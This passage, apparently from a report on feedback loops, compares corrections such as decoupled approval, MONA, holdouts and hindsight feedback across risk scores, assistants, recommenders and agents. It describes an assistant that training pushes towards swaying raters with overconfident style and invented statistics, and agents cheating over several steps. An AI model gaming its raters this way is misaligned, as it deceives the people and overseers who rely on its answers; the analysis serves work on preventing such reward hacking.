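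Hindsight feedback corrects a rater's mistaken forecast, but it doesn't help if the consequences change the rater's standards, as they did for the simulated users in Section 6 who took up smoking and liked it. Waiting would make these users more confident in their high ratings without making the ratings more independent of the system's influence. Hindsight feedback can even reward lasting influence that MONA would not, because the consequences being rated may include a change in the user.

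### Counterparts for risk scores

Fitting a score to records from before the score was used already removes the path from the score to the label, much as a path-specific objective would. The danger returns if an agency compares versions by how well they perform in use, as in Section 4, where scores of 30 and 40 both looked perfectly calibrated.

A court system could use the idea behind decoupled approval by judging each version on records its scores never affected. Suppose the agency tests both versions in a county that releases everyone in the group and doesn't use either score. The recorded rate is 30 percent, so the 40 percent score is wrong, and no version can improve its result by getting people detained. The weakness is that defendants and policing differ between counties, much as audiences differed when Krueger and colleagues swapped recommenders between copies of a news service.

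MONA has no close counterpart for risk scores, because a score doesn't learn a sequence of actions. The counterpart to waiting is a longer follow-up, which shows more of what detention did to Dana and so helps a court judge the decision to detain her. It doesn't show how she would have behaved if the judge had released her.

### Influence that changes after the measurement

Data repairs depend on an estimate of past influence, so they stay accurate only if that influence stays much the same. This is a fair assumption for the PSA, which is a fixed table of points. Judges may come to trust it more or less, but it doesn't develop new ways to affect them.

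Correcting approval scores for a known bias can fail because further training can lead an assistant to other ways of swaying raters. Suppose raters approve 50 percent of plain answers and 60 percent of confident ones with the same content, so the company subtracts 10 points from the approval of confident answers. An even more confident style may raise approval by 15 points, 5 more than the company subtracts. Invented statistics may raise it by another 8 points, which the company doesn't subtract because nobody has measured their effect. Continued training will tend to favour both.

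Defenders of data repairs can reply that the company should keep measuring. If the effect of a habit changes by at most half a point a day and the company measures it weekly, the correction will be off by at most 3.5 points, plus any measurement error. The company can slow the change by limiting how much each version differs from the last. Holdout schemes also need change to be slow, and gradual updates are recommended for predicting from predictions on the same principle.

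The reply is sound for known habits, but keeping pace soon requires many more ratings. If the company halves the change it allows between measurements, it needs twice as many measurements and, by the sample-size formula in Section 8, about four times as many ratings for each, or about eight times as many ratings in all. Measuring one habit also doesn't reveal others. Gold labels are better here because they measure the total error from any cause, though only for answers that someone can check.

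Decoupled approval and MONA don't require an estimate of how strong the influence is, so they are better suited to a system that keeps learning. They require other conditions instead, such as an overseer who can judge a step before seeing where it leads.

| Correction | Main condition | Risk score | Assistant | Recommender | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting towards a named decision | Comparable cases received that decision | Works where judges release some similar people | Works while only some answers have the habit | Works for clicks, less well for settled tastes | Rarely needed, because developers can rerun the task |
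| Past predictions as an input | Outputs vary in ways the features don't explain | Weak for a fixed formula unless decisions vary by chance | Works for single answers, not lasting trust | Works for the next click, not for changed tastes | Rarely needed |
| Unscored holdout | The system doesn't reach the group, and risks change slowly | Works, but shows outcomes under unaided judges | Finds lasting changes, not persuasion by the answer itself | Finds changed tastes but doesn't settle which to serve | No counterpart |
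| Decoupled approval | Influence doesn't favour particular actions | Partly, by testing a score where nobody uses it | Only for changes that affect all ratings alike | Fails if exposure favours the items shown | Works if the condition holds |
| Path-specific objective | A sound causal model and an agreed baseline | Fitting to earlier records already does this | Hard, because information also changes opinions | Suitable in principle, but the baseline is disputed | Works if developers can identify the paths to block |
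| MONA | An independent overseer can judge each step | No close counterpart | Removes credit for later ratings, not for a misleading answer | Removes credit for changing tastes, and for some real benefits | Works against cheating over several steps |
| Feedback after consequences | Consequences appear without changing the rater's standards | Helps to judge detention, not risk under release | Works for advice that later proves right or wrong | Fails if viewing changes the user's tastes | Helps if faults appear later and the agent can't hide them |
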